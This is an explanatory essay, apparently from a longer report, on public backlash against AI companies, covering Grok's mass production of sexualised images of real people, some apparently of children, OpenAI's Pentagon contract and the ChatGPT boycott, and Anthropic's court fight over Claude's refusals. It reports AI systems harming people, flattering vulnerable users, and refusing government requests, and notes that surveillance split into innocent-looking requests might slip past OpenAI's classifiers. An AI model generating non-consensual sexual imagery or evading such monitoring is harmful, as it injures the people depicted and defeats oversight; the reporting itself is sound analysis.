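One target was Ashley St. Clair, a conservative commentator and the mother of one of Musk's children. In *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*, Nolan (2026) reports her account that users turned photos from her profile into explicit images, some of which showed her as a minor. St. Clair said that after she spoke out, X took away her paid verified status without a refund. Many other victims said X had not answered their reports and the pictures stayed online.

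### Counting the images

Genevieve Oh, a social media and deepfake researcher, examined the images that Grok's account posted on X over 24 hours in early January 2026. She found that about 6,700 an hour were sexually suggestive or undressed someone, which was 85 percent of everything the account produced. The five leading websites for sexualised deepfakes averaged 79 new undressing images an hour. This comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because the Grok figure includes pictures that were merely suggestive. The Grok figure also covers only one day. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* dates that day to late December instead, and treats 6,700 an hour as the maximum.

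The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok produced between 29 December and 8 January. With the help of AI, it classified 12,995 of the sampled images as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. At that rate, Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. The group also found 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children, which scales up to about 23,000.

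Sampling error is small for the larger estimate, but the estimate for children is based on only 101 pictures. Even if the group classified every picture correctly, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) gives the figure as "at least" 23,000 such images, but the true number could also be lower.

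The age of someone in a generated picture is also hard to judge. AI Forensics, a Paris nonprofit, analysed more than 20,000 Grok images and found that over half showed people in "minimal attire". About 2 percent of those people appeared to be 18 or younger, but the researcher used Google's Gemini to estimate their ages, according to Computer Weekly. The 2 percent may also include adults, since it counts 18-year-olds.

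The Center for Countering Digital Hate did not assess whether people had consented to the edits, according to Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*. Its total of 3 million images may therefore include photos that users altered of themselves, and it is not a count of victims. The New York Times made a narrower estimate of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. Its reporters ran 525,000 of Grok's posts through two AI models, one to detect women and one to detect sexual content, then checked a selection by hand, according to a copy of the article that the US House of Representatives (2026) published.

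The center's estimate works out at about 11,400 sexualised images an hour, far more than Oh found. The estimates differ mainly because Oh's figures imply that Grok posted roughly 7,900 images of all kinds an hour, while the center's imply 17,400. Oh may have picked a quieter day or missed some posts. But Oh, the center and AI Forensics all found that more than half of the images were sexualised or showed people wearing very little.

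### From bikini jokes to a block

The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days* reports that Musk joined in at first, reposting generated pictures of himself and others, including Bill Gates, in bikinis. He later warned that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, which put the responsibility on users. xAI sent an automated reply, "Legacy Media Lies," when Nolan asked for comment.

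On 9 January Grok began telling people on X that they needed a paid subscription to generate or edit images. The feature had been free with daily limits and remained free in the separate Grok app, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). TechSpot (2026) adds that the restriction covered only public requests to Grok, so people without a subscription could still edit photographs elsewhere on X. The restriction probably made the abuse less visible and harder to copy, but it did not stop anyone determined to do it.

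In theory, X could identify paying users more easily. Henry Ajder, a British expert on deepfakes, told Nolan that people can give false details, and that identifying an offender does not prevent the image from being made. St. Clair said that many of the accounts targeting her were already verified. The British government called the change insulting to victims and said it had turned making unlawful images "into a premium service".

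On 14 January, X went further and announced that Grok's account would no longer edit photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing for any user, including subscribers (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*). X also said it would stop users from generating new images of real people in bikinis or underwear, but only in countries where such images are illegal.

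Hours earlier, Musk had written that he knew of no "naked underage images" from Grok, adding "Literally zero". The Center for Countering Digital Hate had counted sexualised images of children, naked or not, so his statement does not contradict its estimate. He also asked whether anyone could break Grok's image moderation.

Journalists soon found that the new limits had gaps. The Verge reported that people with free accounts in Britain could still use Grok to undress real women in photographs, although X said it was blocking such images there. The separate Grok app could reportedly still do this too, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

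In June, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's own website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). xAI had failed to remove them, though some may have dated from before the January limits. Findings reported by Reuters are stronger evidence, because they show that Grok made sexualised images even after users said the people in them had not consented (The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026)).

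### Public outrage and state action

Governments became involved within a week of the feature's launch. The table compares their first steps with the company's changes.

| January 2026 | Governments and regulators | X and xAI |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Ofcom, the British media regulator, contacts X and sets a deadline of 9 January for an explanation | |
| 8 | The European Commission orders X to keep its documents on Grok | |
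| 9 | Ofcom's deadline expires | X limits public image requests to subscribers |
| 10–11 | Indonesia blocks Grok, and Malaysia follows a day later | |
| 12 | Ofcom opens a formal investigation | |
| 14 | California's attorney general announces an inquiry | X announces the block on revealing edits |
| 26 | The European Commission opens a formal investigation | |

X announced no change to the feature until the day Ofcom's deadline expired. By the time it blocked revealing edits, two countries had cut off Grok and X faced a possible fine of up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, according to Ofcom (2026). The California inquiry probably came too late to influence the block, which X would have needed some time to prepare. X limited new images only where they were illegal, which also suggests that it was thinking about the law.

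But officials were reacting to the same pictures as everyone else, and Ofcom would probably not have written to X so quickly without the outcry. The ban on revealing edits also applied worldwide, not just in the countries where X said such images were illegal, so legal risk in those countries does not fully explain it. X may also have worried about its place in the app stores. Three Democratic senators had asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok, and 28 civil society groups made a similar request on 14 January, according to Channels TV's *Musk’s Grok Barred From Undressing Images After Global Backlash* (2026).

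Malaysia's communications minister said on 15 January that X's measures were "not done in totality" and that the country would unblock Grok once X could prevent the harmful images.

On 3 February, Ofcom decided that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). Britain's Online Safety Act covers X because users share material there, but it does not cover how the standalone Grok service generates images, as Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains. Ofcom therefore continued to investigate only X and announced an audit in which its researchers would test Grok on X from their own accounts.

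In October Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content. Its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) says that X immediately corrected a fault in its age checks for pornography when Ofcom pointed it out. The fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok. By October Ofcom had not issued even a provisional finding on the main question of whether X broke its duty to protect people from illegal images.

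The European investigation was also unfinished in early December. The European Commission said in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) that it would examine whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires very large platforms to assess and reduce such risks, and the Commission can fine X up to 6 percent of its annual revenue. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a risk, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". An EU ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect that week. Vergnolle questions whether Europe needs new rules when it has yet to enforce the ones X may already have broken.

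In the United States, three Tennessee teenagers filed a class action against xAI in March. On 23 November, Virginia and Oregon sued X and SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which had by then become the parent of X and xAI. Barmann (2026), in *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images*, had seen no news of the California inquiry by that date. Virginia wants $2,500 for each wilful violation of its consumer protection law, and both states want stronger safeguards. The company replied that such images were "abhorrent" and that people who try to make them should be prosecuted, much as Musk had argued in January.

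### Why xAI gave way more slowly

X took 16 days to stop Grok's account from undressing people in images. Meta withdrew its Muse Image feature in three days, and OpenAI was just as quick to promise the owners of characters more control over their use in Sora. However, OpenAI also took 16 days to pause videos of Martin Luther King Jr. Neither Meta nor OpenAI responded to critics with jokes or an automated insult.

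Ownership explains part of this. Musk controlled both companies, and neither had publicly traded shares in January, so an outcry could not lower their share prices in the way King measured. But Mark Zuckerberg also controls Meta through his voting shares, and Meta gave in, so an owner's ability to ignore critics does not explain why he would want to. Investors may have more influence now. When SpaceX prepared to sell shares to the public, it estimated the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million, according to Clubic.

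xAI's brand is probably a better explanation for its slow retreat. Virginia's lawsuit quotes the company promoting Grok as a chatbot that would "answer spicy questions that are rejected by most other AI systems", and xAI also sold a "spicy mode". Gemini's images of Black Nazi soldiers had embarrassed Google, but for xAI, condemnation from journalists and officials could look like proof that Grok was as daring as advertised, and retreating quickly would have made it look like its competitors. Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, went further and said that weak safeguards were "not a failure but a feature". The marketing supports his claim, though he has an interest in making it because he is trying to win the lawsuit.

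xAI had another reason to hesitate because, if Oh's count is right, a complete block on sexualised pictures would have blocked most of the images people were publicly asking Grok to make. Instagram also depends more than X on people who post personal photographs, so Meta risked more by upsetting them. Still, on 9 January X stopped most users from publicly requesting images, so it was willing to give up much of that activity.

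Politics explains the events of January less well than it explains what followed. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the US Justice Department backed X's court challenge to a separate €120 million fine under the Digital Services Act, its second intervention for a Musk company in three months. Support from Washington may encourage X to resist European regulators, but this intervention came eight months after the outcry. X had also offered changes to settle the violations behind that fine, and the EU accepted them in July, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026). The American critics came from both parties. The attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon are Democrats, but Focal News' *Oregon AG Sues Musk's X and xAI Over Grok's Explicit Deepfakes* (2026) describes an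 earlier bipartisan demand for safeguards from 35 attorneys general.

xAI may also have lacked the staff to react quickly. Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. A team that small would struggle to build a reliable filter in a week. But xAI could have switched off photo editing while it built one, as Google did with Gemini's pictures of people, and it chose to keep the feature running.

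## OpenAI's Pentagon contract and the ChatGPT boycott

On 27 February 2026 OpenAI agreed to let the US military use its models on classified networks. A few hours earlier, the Trump administration had cut off OpenAI's rival Anthropic for refusing to let the military use its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Many people deleted ChatGPT that weekend, and by Monday OpenAI had added new limits on surveillance to its contract.

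### Anthropic's two exceptions

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms for the military permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

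In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive argued that the law was not enough (Amodei, 2026). The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and he argued that AI could combine these scattered records into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He also thought current models were too unreliable for weapons that select and attack targets without a human, though he accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence.

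On 24 February the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, which lets the government shut a company out of defense contracts because its products might expose the military to spying or sabotage. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei pointed out that these threats were contradictory, since the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential.

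Anthropic still refused. On the afternoon of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced the label. Sam Altman then announced OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon, although he had supported Anthropic's position earlier that week. He admitted that the deal "was definitely rushed, and the optics don't look good" (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*). He said he had wanted to calm the conflict between the Pentagon and the AI industry, and he called the label on Anthropic a very bad decision.

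### How many people left ChatGPT

"Cancel ChatGPT" spread across Reddit and X, and some users posted guides to moving to Claude, according to *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295 percent on Saturday 28 February compared with the day before, according to the most widely quoted figure, from the market research firm Sensor Tower (Lee, 2026, *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*).

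That figure is the increase in daily deletions of the app, not the share of users who left. If 50 million Americans had the app and 20,000 deleted it on an ordinary day (both numbers are invented), a rise of 295 percent would bring the day's total to 79,000, or about 0.16 percent of users. Lee also reported that uninstalls from 28 February to 3 March averaged 200 percent above the previous month's level. In the same example, that would mean 160,000 extra deletions over the four days, or about 0.3 percent of users. Deleting the app also doesn't cancel a subscription, and people can still use ChatGPT in a browser.

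New US downloads of ChatGPT rose 14 percent on Friday, then fell 13 percent on Saturday and another 5 percent on Sunday, which left them roughly 6 percent below Thursday's level. Claude's downloads rose 37 percent on Friday and 51 percent on Saturday, more than doubling in two days. On 2 March Claude had more US downloads than ChatGPT for the first time, although ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times as large.

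Claude was already becoming more popular before the dispute. Anthropic had advertised during the Super Bowl in February, mocking OpenAI's plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Claude ranked 42nd in Apple's App Store before those advertisements and stayed in the top ten afterwards. Lee reports that Claude was still more than 20 places below the top spot on 22 February, which suggests a slower climb. The contract is still the most likely reason for the sudden jump that weekend, because one-star reviews of ChatGPT increased almost ninefold on the Saturday, and a month-old advertising campaign is unlikely to have caused that.

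QuitGPT, a campaign urging people to leave ChatGPT, claimed between 1.5 million and 2.5 million supporters. This was its own count of pledges and other actions, and some people who pledged to cancel may not have done so. Even if 2.5 million people had left, they would have been about 0.3 percent of the 800 million who used ChatGPT each week in October 2025. OpenAI could have lost a larger share of its revenue if many of them were paying subscribers.

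Lee's data end on 3 March, too early to show whether the people who left came back. On Sunday, ChatGPT's daily users in the United States were about 2 percent below the previous week's level, and on Monday its worldwide daily users rose 3 percent. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) called the long-term effect on Anthropic's business unclear. The boycott was a shock to ChatGPT's reputation, but these figures do not suggest that ChatGPT lost a large part of its audience.

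### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI published an extract from the contract on 28 February and announced additional language on 2 March, both in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). ("Department of War" is the administration's name for the Department of Defense.)

| Subject | Terms published on 28 February | Addition announced on 2 March |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | "All lawful purposes", in line with operational requirements and safety protocols | None |
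| Autonomous weapons | The system may not direct them independently where law, regulation or the department's policy requires human control | None |
| Other high-stakes decisions | The system may not take decisions that need a human's approval under the same rules | None |
| Surveillance of Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring" of their private information, "as consistent with these authorities" | No intentional use for "domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", consistent with applicable laws |
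| Personal data bought from companies | Not mentioned | No deliberate tracking or monitoring of Americans with such data |
| Domestic law enforcement | Only as permitted by the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the military's role in policing, and other laws | None |
| Intelligence agencies such as the NSA | Not mentioned | They would need a new agreement, according to OpenAI, though the clauses it quoted do not include this |

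The addition about purchased data is the clearest concession. On Saturday night Altman and his colleagues answered questions on X, where many sceptics asked about phone location records and data from fitness apps. Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, replied, "We can't protect against a government agency buying commercially available datasets", but said the contract banned mass domestic surveillance. By Monday the contract also explicitly covered the use of purchased data. The Pentagon can still buy the records, but it has agreed not to use OpenAI's system to track Americans with them.

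Backlash very probably caused this change. OpenAI made it within three days, and it addressed a point critics had pressed. When Altman announced his plan to amend the contract, he wrote, "We shouldn't have rushed to get this out on Friday", according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract*. The Pentagon also had to agree to the change. It had told OpenAI that it considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it, so it may have given up little by accepting the new clauses. It may also have wanted to help its new supplier through the backlash.

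### What "all lawful purposes" still allows

Even some OpenAI employees doubted the original terms. Leo Gao, who works on aligning AI models with human intentions, accused the company of accepting "all lawful purposes" and then adding "window dressing" to suggest further limits. If a contract allows all lawful uses, listing laws that the customer must obey may add very little.

Mulligan answered that laws can change, and argued that OpenAI had protected itself against the government loosening the current rules by writing them into the contract. Charles Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI partly agreed, saying the contract seemed to hold the Pentagon to existing interpretations of surveillance law. But the limits on autonomous weapons rest partly on the Pentagon's own policy, which it can rewrite at any time, and he saw nothing in the published text requiring it to keep the current version.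 He added that nobody could judge the limits properly without the whole contract, which OpenAI says it cannot publish because the system is classified.

The March additions did not affect Bullock's point about weapons. The weapons clause applies only where some rule already requires human control. The contract also requires testing of AI in autonomous systems before deployment, which implies that the military may use it there. Amodei had wanted a ban that applied regardless of what the rules required.

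OpenAI relies on technical controls to close this gap. It runs its models only in the cloud, not on the devices that would have to guide a weapon, and it operates classifiers that can block requests. OpenAI engineers and safety researchers with security clearance also monitor the work. OpenAI argues that this protects people better than the approach taken by Anthropic, which it says removed some of Claude's usual safeguards and relied mainly on contract terms. Boaz Barak, an OpenAI safety researcher, thought Anthropic had "unrealistic expectations for the contract stuff", since the Pentagon would interpret any wording for itself.

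Barak has a point, because a supplier that cannot monitor a ban has to trust the customer to follow it. The district court found that Anthropic could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing its policy. But OpenAI's controls also have gaps. A model in a data centre could presumably still pick targets for a weapon with a network connection, and a classifier may not recognise surveillance if an analyst divides it into innocent-looking requests. OpenAI says it could end the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms, but doing so would risk the kind of retaliation that Anthropic had just suffered.

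The new surveillance clauses also cover only what the Pentagon does intentionally. Anthropic had warned during its negotiations that an AI system might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, and the published wording doesn't clearly rule that out.

Jeremy Lewin, a senior US official, said that OpenAI and xAI had both accepted a compromise that Anthropic had rejected, according to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*. If he was right, Anthropic could have had much the same contract that OpenAI first signed, so the public comparison between the two companies was fair in that respect.

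### The employees' letter

Before OpenAI signed the Pentagon contract, some of its employees joined Google staff in signing the open letter "We Will Not Be Divided". They asked both companies' leaders to "continue to refuse" the Pentagon's demands to use their models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing people without human oversight, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*. The Decoder's early count was nearly 50 signatures from OpenAI and 175 from Google. Fortune (2026) reported nearly 900 in total by 10 March.

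The letter did not prevent the deal, although OpenAI would say its contract forbids what the signatories feared. The letter may have had more influence on the additions. Kahn thought some of the executives' posts that weekend were meant to reassure OpenAI's staff. Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led the company's hardware and robotics work, left over the controversy. Employees and customers were angry about the contract at the same time, so it isn't possible to say which group influenced OpenAI more. But OpenAI can't easily dismiss an employee's public doubts about a safeguard as uninformed, and executives are harder to replace than subscribers.

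Employees of both companies, acting in a personal capacity, also filed a court brief supporting Anthropic. Staff rarely help a direct competitor this way, so the brief suggests that the signers saw the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic as a threat to their own employers too.

### Anthropic in court

The Pentagon sent Anthropic two letters labeling it a supply-chain risk, each under a different law. Anthropic had to challenge them in separate courts (Wiley Connect, *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*), and it filed both cases on 9 March. Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on 26 March, but on 8 April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other label while it considered the case (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*, 2026).

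On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a fair process. The government first argued that Anthropic could secretly tamper with Claude after the military installed it, but later retreated from this claim and cited a lack of "trust" instead. Lin noted that the Pentagon had continued to negotiate with Anthropic right after labelling it, writing "we are very close here", which would be odd if it suspected the company of sabotage. She also found that Hegseth had no authority to ban defence contractors from all business with the company.

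The Washington court voted two to one on 25 September to uphold the supply chain risk label it was reviewing. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. He noted that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. On free speech, the majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because it campaigned for AI regulation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

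The judges disagreed partly about how to interpret Claude's past refusals. Lin examined an incident the government had cited repeatedly, in which Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. She found that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version, not the one built for national security work, and that Anthropic had promptly helped solve the problem. The Washington majority treated refusals of government requests as evidence that Claude might fail during a military operation.

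Lin's ruling was still in effect in late September, but it did not remove the label that the Washington court had upheld. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear that case. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, the company argued that the decision exposes American firms to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

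Anthropic's popularity with the public did not protect it from the government. The company told the Washington court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A weekend at the top of the App Store was unlikely to make up for losses on that scale. Angering the government could cost Anthropic much more than annoying customers cost OpenAI.

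### An easy exit over an invisible use

ChatGPT customers who disliked OpenAI's contract could install a chatbot of similar quality within minutes, and Anthropic had recently released a tool for importing their saved memories into Claude. Contributors to Stack Overflow, by contrast, could not take their reputations to another site, and GPT-4o's admirers could not find their companions in a competitor's product. Anthropic had also just refused, very publicly, the terms that ChatGPT's customers objected to, so OpenAI could tell fairly clearly why they were leaving, which companies can seldom do from departures alone.

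OpenAI and Anthropic differed less than some people who switched from ChatGPT to Claude may have realised. Amodei was proud that the military used Claude for intelligence analysis and operational planning, and after the break he offered to keep supplying it at nominal cost during the transition. People who switched because they opposed all military use of AI had moved to a company that wanted to keep supplying the military.

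The contract also did not change ChatGPT, so users were not protesting about a worse service, nor were they protesting about the use of their own work, voices or pictures. In Suchman's terms, they questioned OpenAI's moral legitimacy, while its pragmatic legitimacy, which rests on the product's usefulness, was unchanged. Customers have boycotted companies over conduct elsewhere before, as Germans did in 1995 over Shell's plan to sink the Brent Spar, an oil storage buoy. But journalists could film the Brent Spar and anyone could check whether Shell had sunk it, whereas outsiders could not easily check how the Pentagon used OpenAI's models.

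Reporters tested the limits that X announced on Grok and found gaps, but nobody outside can test a classified system this way. ChatGPT's users therefore cannot check whether the Pentagon is following the clauses that OpenAI added in March, and OpenAI may not be free to tell them if the Pentagon breaks those clauses.

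## Does backlash track real harm?

Many people deleted ChatGPT over OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, although nobody outside the Pentagon can tell whether OpenAI's models have helped it to harm anyone. Grok produced sexualised images of real people, probably millions of them, but X took longer to respond to the backlash than Meta did to backlash over a tool for making birthday cards. The table compares all eight groups of cases.

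| Cases | Evidence of harm | Who bore it | Who protested | What the company conceded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image generators | Limited: artists' lost income is plausible but hard to measure, and Gemini's pictures were false and offensive | Artists, people whom the pictures misrepresented | Artists, users, conservative media | Google: a six-month pause. OpenAI: nothing on the Ghibli style |
| Training data | Little measured injury, but a clear loss of control | Contributors, authors, customers | The same people, privacy groups | Much on the wording of terms, little on sales of data |
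| The Sky voice | A real resemblance, but no good evidence of cloning | Johansson | Johansson, then the public | Everything she could expect: OpenAI withdrew the voice |
| GPT-4o | Serious: deaths, delusions and worse answers in a crisis, though cause and frequency are uncertain | Vulnerable users and their families | Mostly users who wanted to keep the model | Six more months for subscribers |
| Companion chatbots | Serious for some teenagers, frequency unknown | Teenagers and their families | Parents, politicians, campaign groups | A great deal, slowly and under legal pressure |
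| Sora 2 and Muse Image | Well-documented use without consent, little measured injury | Actors, families of the dead, owners of characters, Instagram users | The same people, unions | Much, within days or weeks |
| Grok | Strong: huge numbers of sexualised images, some apparently of children | Mostly women, some children | Victims, politicians, campaign groups | A block after 16 days, with gaps |
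| Pentagon contract | None that outsiders can see | Possibly people under surveillance or attack | Customers, employees | New limits on surveillance, none on weapons |

The evidence of harm is strongest for Grok, GPT-4o and the companion chatbots. X gave way late and only in part, and OpenAI's fastest concession over GPT-4o was to bring the model back. Character.AI banned minors from open-ended chat, perhaps the largest concession in the table, but only a year after the first lawsuit. Johansson and Instagram's users had suffered much less measurable harm, yet they got most of what they wanted within days. Serious harm seems to lead to large concessions mainly when courts or regulators take it up.

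Much of this ranking rests on judgement, because deaths, lost commissions and humiliating pictures can't be measured in a common unit. Someone who expects image generators to destroy illustrators' livelihoods would rank the first row much higher, and could be right, because that damage would build up slowly. The evidence on chatbots comes partly from allegations in lawsuits. All eight groups became public controversies, so the table can't show how often AI companies do harm that nobody protests.

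### Why alarm and measured risk diverge

Researchers noticed the same mismatch decades ago with nuclear power and toxic waste. In *Perception of risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic describes two qualities that help explain people's alarm about hazardous technologies. People dread risks that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic or unfairly distributed. They also fear unfamiliar risks, which are new, hard to observe or slow to show their effects. Nuclear power scores highly on both, and military AI probably does too. A chatbot that flatters its users is unfamiliar, but until someone dies it inspires little dread.

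*The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) tries to explain how a small event can have enormous consequences. News of the event passes through "amplification stations", such as scientists, journalists, activists and friends, who each strengthen some parts of the message and weaken others. The news alarms people more if there is a lot of it, if experts disagree, or if it is dramatic or evokes a powerful symbol such as a mushroom cloud. People then act on their alarm, and the effects spread. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 was unlikely to kill anyone, but it devastated the plant's owner and led to stricter rules for the whole industry.

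Backlash can also hurt companies that did nothing wrong. When Switzerland recalled 200 tons of a contaminated cheese, rival French producers were pleased until total worldwide sales of that type of cheese fell by more than 25 percent. The public can also take serious dangers too lightly. Kasperson and colleagues give smoking and indoor radon, a natural radioactive gas, as examples.

They also borrow Slovic's idea of signal value, meaning what an event suggests about the future. A train crash that kills many people may cause little wider alarm because people think they understand trains. A minor fault in a nuclear reactor can frighten them more if it suggests nobody is in control. Gemini's images of Black Nazi soldiers injured nobody, but they suggested Google could not predict what its AI would do.

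Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, defines risk as the sum of "hazard", the expected death rate, and "outrage", everything else that upsets people. Outrage grows when people have not chosen a risk, cannot control it, do not share in its benefits or distrust whoever is managing it. Being forced down a mountain on skis is much more upsetting than choosing to ski, even if the chance of a broken leg is the same. Sandman puts the correlation between how much a risk harms people and how much it upsets them at only 0.2, according to BCcampus. If that is right, differences in harm account for about 4 percent of the variation in how upset people are.

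These ideas fit the AI cases rather well. Meta's feature used people who had not volunteered, and Stack Overflow sold its contributors' work without sharing the money with them. Sandman argues that such factors "are not distortions" but part of what people mean by risk. He may be right about the word, but if risk includes outrage, then backlash tracks risk by definition. Keeping hazard and outrage separate is more useful because it lets us ask how often they coincide.

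### Famous victims and visible harms

Fame seems to help people get a remedy. OpenAI withdrew its Sky voice within a week of the demonstration that upset Johansson, and it paused videos of Martin Luther King Jr. after his family objected. Neal Shah, the researcher whose face appeared in fraudulent supplement advertisements, repeatedly reported them to Meta, but they stayed up. But stopping fraud is harder than withdrawing a single feature, so fame is not the only difference between these cases.

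Other cases fit the claim less well. Ashley St. Clair was well known too, but she said she lost her verified status for complaining about Grok. Adam Raine's parents were unknown, but OpenAI promised parental controls a week after they sued. Famous people usually have lawyers, agents and a union, and those may matter more than fame itself. A private person with a strong lawsuit can sometimes get the same attention.

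Visible harms seem to draw more protest. Grok posted its pictures publicly, beside the requests that produced them, while conversations about suicide took place privately on teenagers' phones. In April 2025, people shared GPT-4o's praise for a soggy cereal cafe, which was funny and harmless. Reporters uncovered the dangerous conversations only months later. This is close to what Kasperson and colleagues would expect, because screenshots are dramatic and easy to repost.

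People seem to need something they can quote or show to each other before they object, and it can be a sentence in a contract as easily as a picture. Nobody could see the harm the Pentagon contract might do, but people could read OpenAI's announcement and compare it with Anthropic's refusal. Zoom's clause on machine learning was public for four months before a tweet made people angry about it, and Meta's rules for chatbots caused no outcry until Reuters obtained them. Harms that leave nothing to quote or show, such as a gradual loss of friends or of freelance work, are likely to get too little attention.

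### Loud minorities and loyal users

A small number of people can make a backlash look widespread, because journalists and executives see the protest but can't see the users who don't take part. A few very active accounts wrote many of the #Keep4o posts, and only a small fraction of ChatGPT's users took part in the surge of uninstalls.

A loud reaction can also make opinions seem simpler than they are. In early 2026, developers at the social network Bluesky released Attie, an AI tool for building custom feeds, and it soon became the network's second-most-blocked account. News reports blamed an anti-AI user base. In *Okay, I've Actually Softened My Take on This*, Mahinpei, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people from Bluesky and a similar network, Mastodon, about seven possible uses of generative AI, such as correcting a post's grammar or illustrating it. The participants'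 answers depended on the technology, how a platform introduced it and what people used it for. Twenty volunteers can't show how common each view is, but their answers show distinctions that a block can't express, such as being willing to accept Attie only on certain conditions.

Britain's consultation on copyright and AI had a similar problem, because people chose whether to respond and those who felt strongly were probably more likely to do so. Of the roughly 10,100 responses through its online portal, 88 percent supported requiring AI companies to license copyrighted work in every case, and 3 percent supported the opt-out system that the government preferred. *Dream Machine* (Woodbridge and O'Hare, 2026) compares this result with a survey by Adobe, which sells generative AI tools. In that survey, 86 percent of 16,000 creators said they used generative AI. The two figures are compatible,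 because a designer can use an image generator every day and still think its maker should have paid for the training pictures.

Protesters may be unusually angry but fairly typical in what they want. *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (2025) reports that almost all the creative workers interviewed wanted companies to ask before training on their work. The number of people who object also matters less when a company has wronged particular people. Most X users never appeared in Grok's pictures, but the women who did would have had a good complaint even if nobody else had cared.

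GPT-4o's admirers show that people may also fight to keep a product that harms others, or even themselves. Replika's subscribers had done much the same when the company removed erotic role-play. Sandman's account helps explain this, because these users had chosen the risk and felt the company was taking control away from them. But their protest could not show that GPT-4o was safe, because the people it had harmed most were in hospital or dead and could not post about it.

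### How much water AI uses

Water use has become one of the most common complaints about AI, and unlike most of the others, it can be checked against numbers. Masanet (2026), in *Estimating data center water use*, counts about 8,000 English-language news stories mentioning data centres and water in 2021, more than 24,000 in 2025 and over 50,000 in the first half of 2026.

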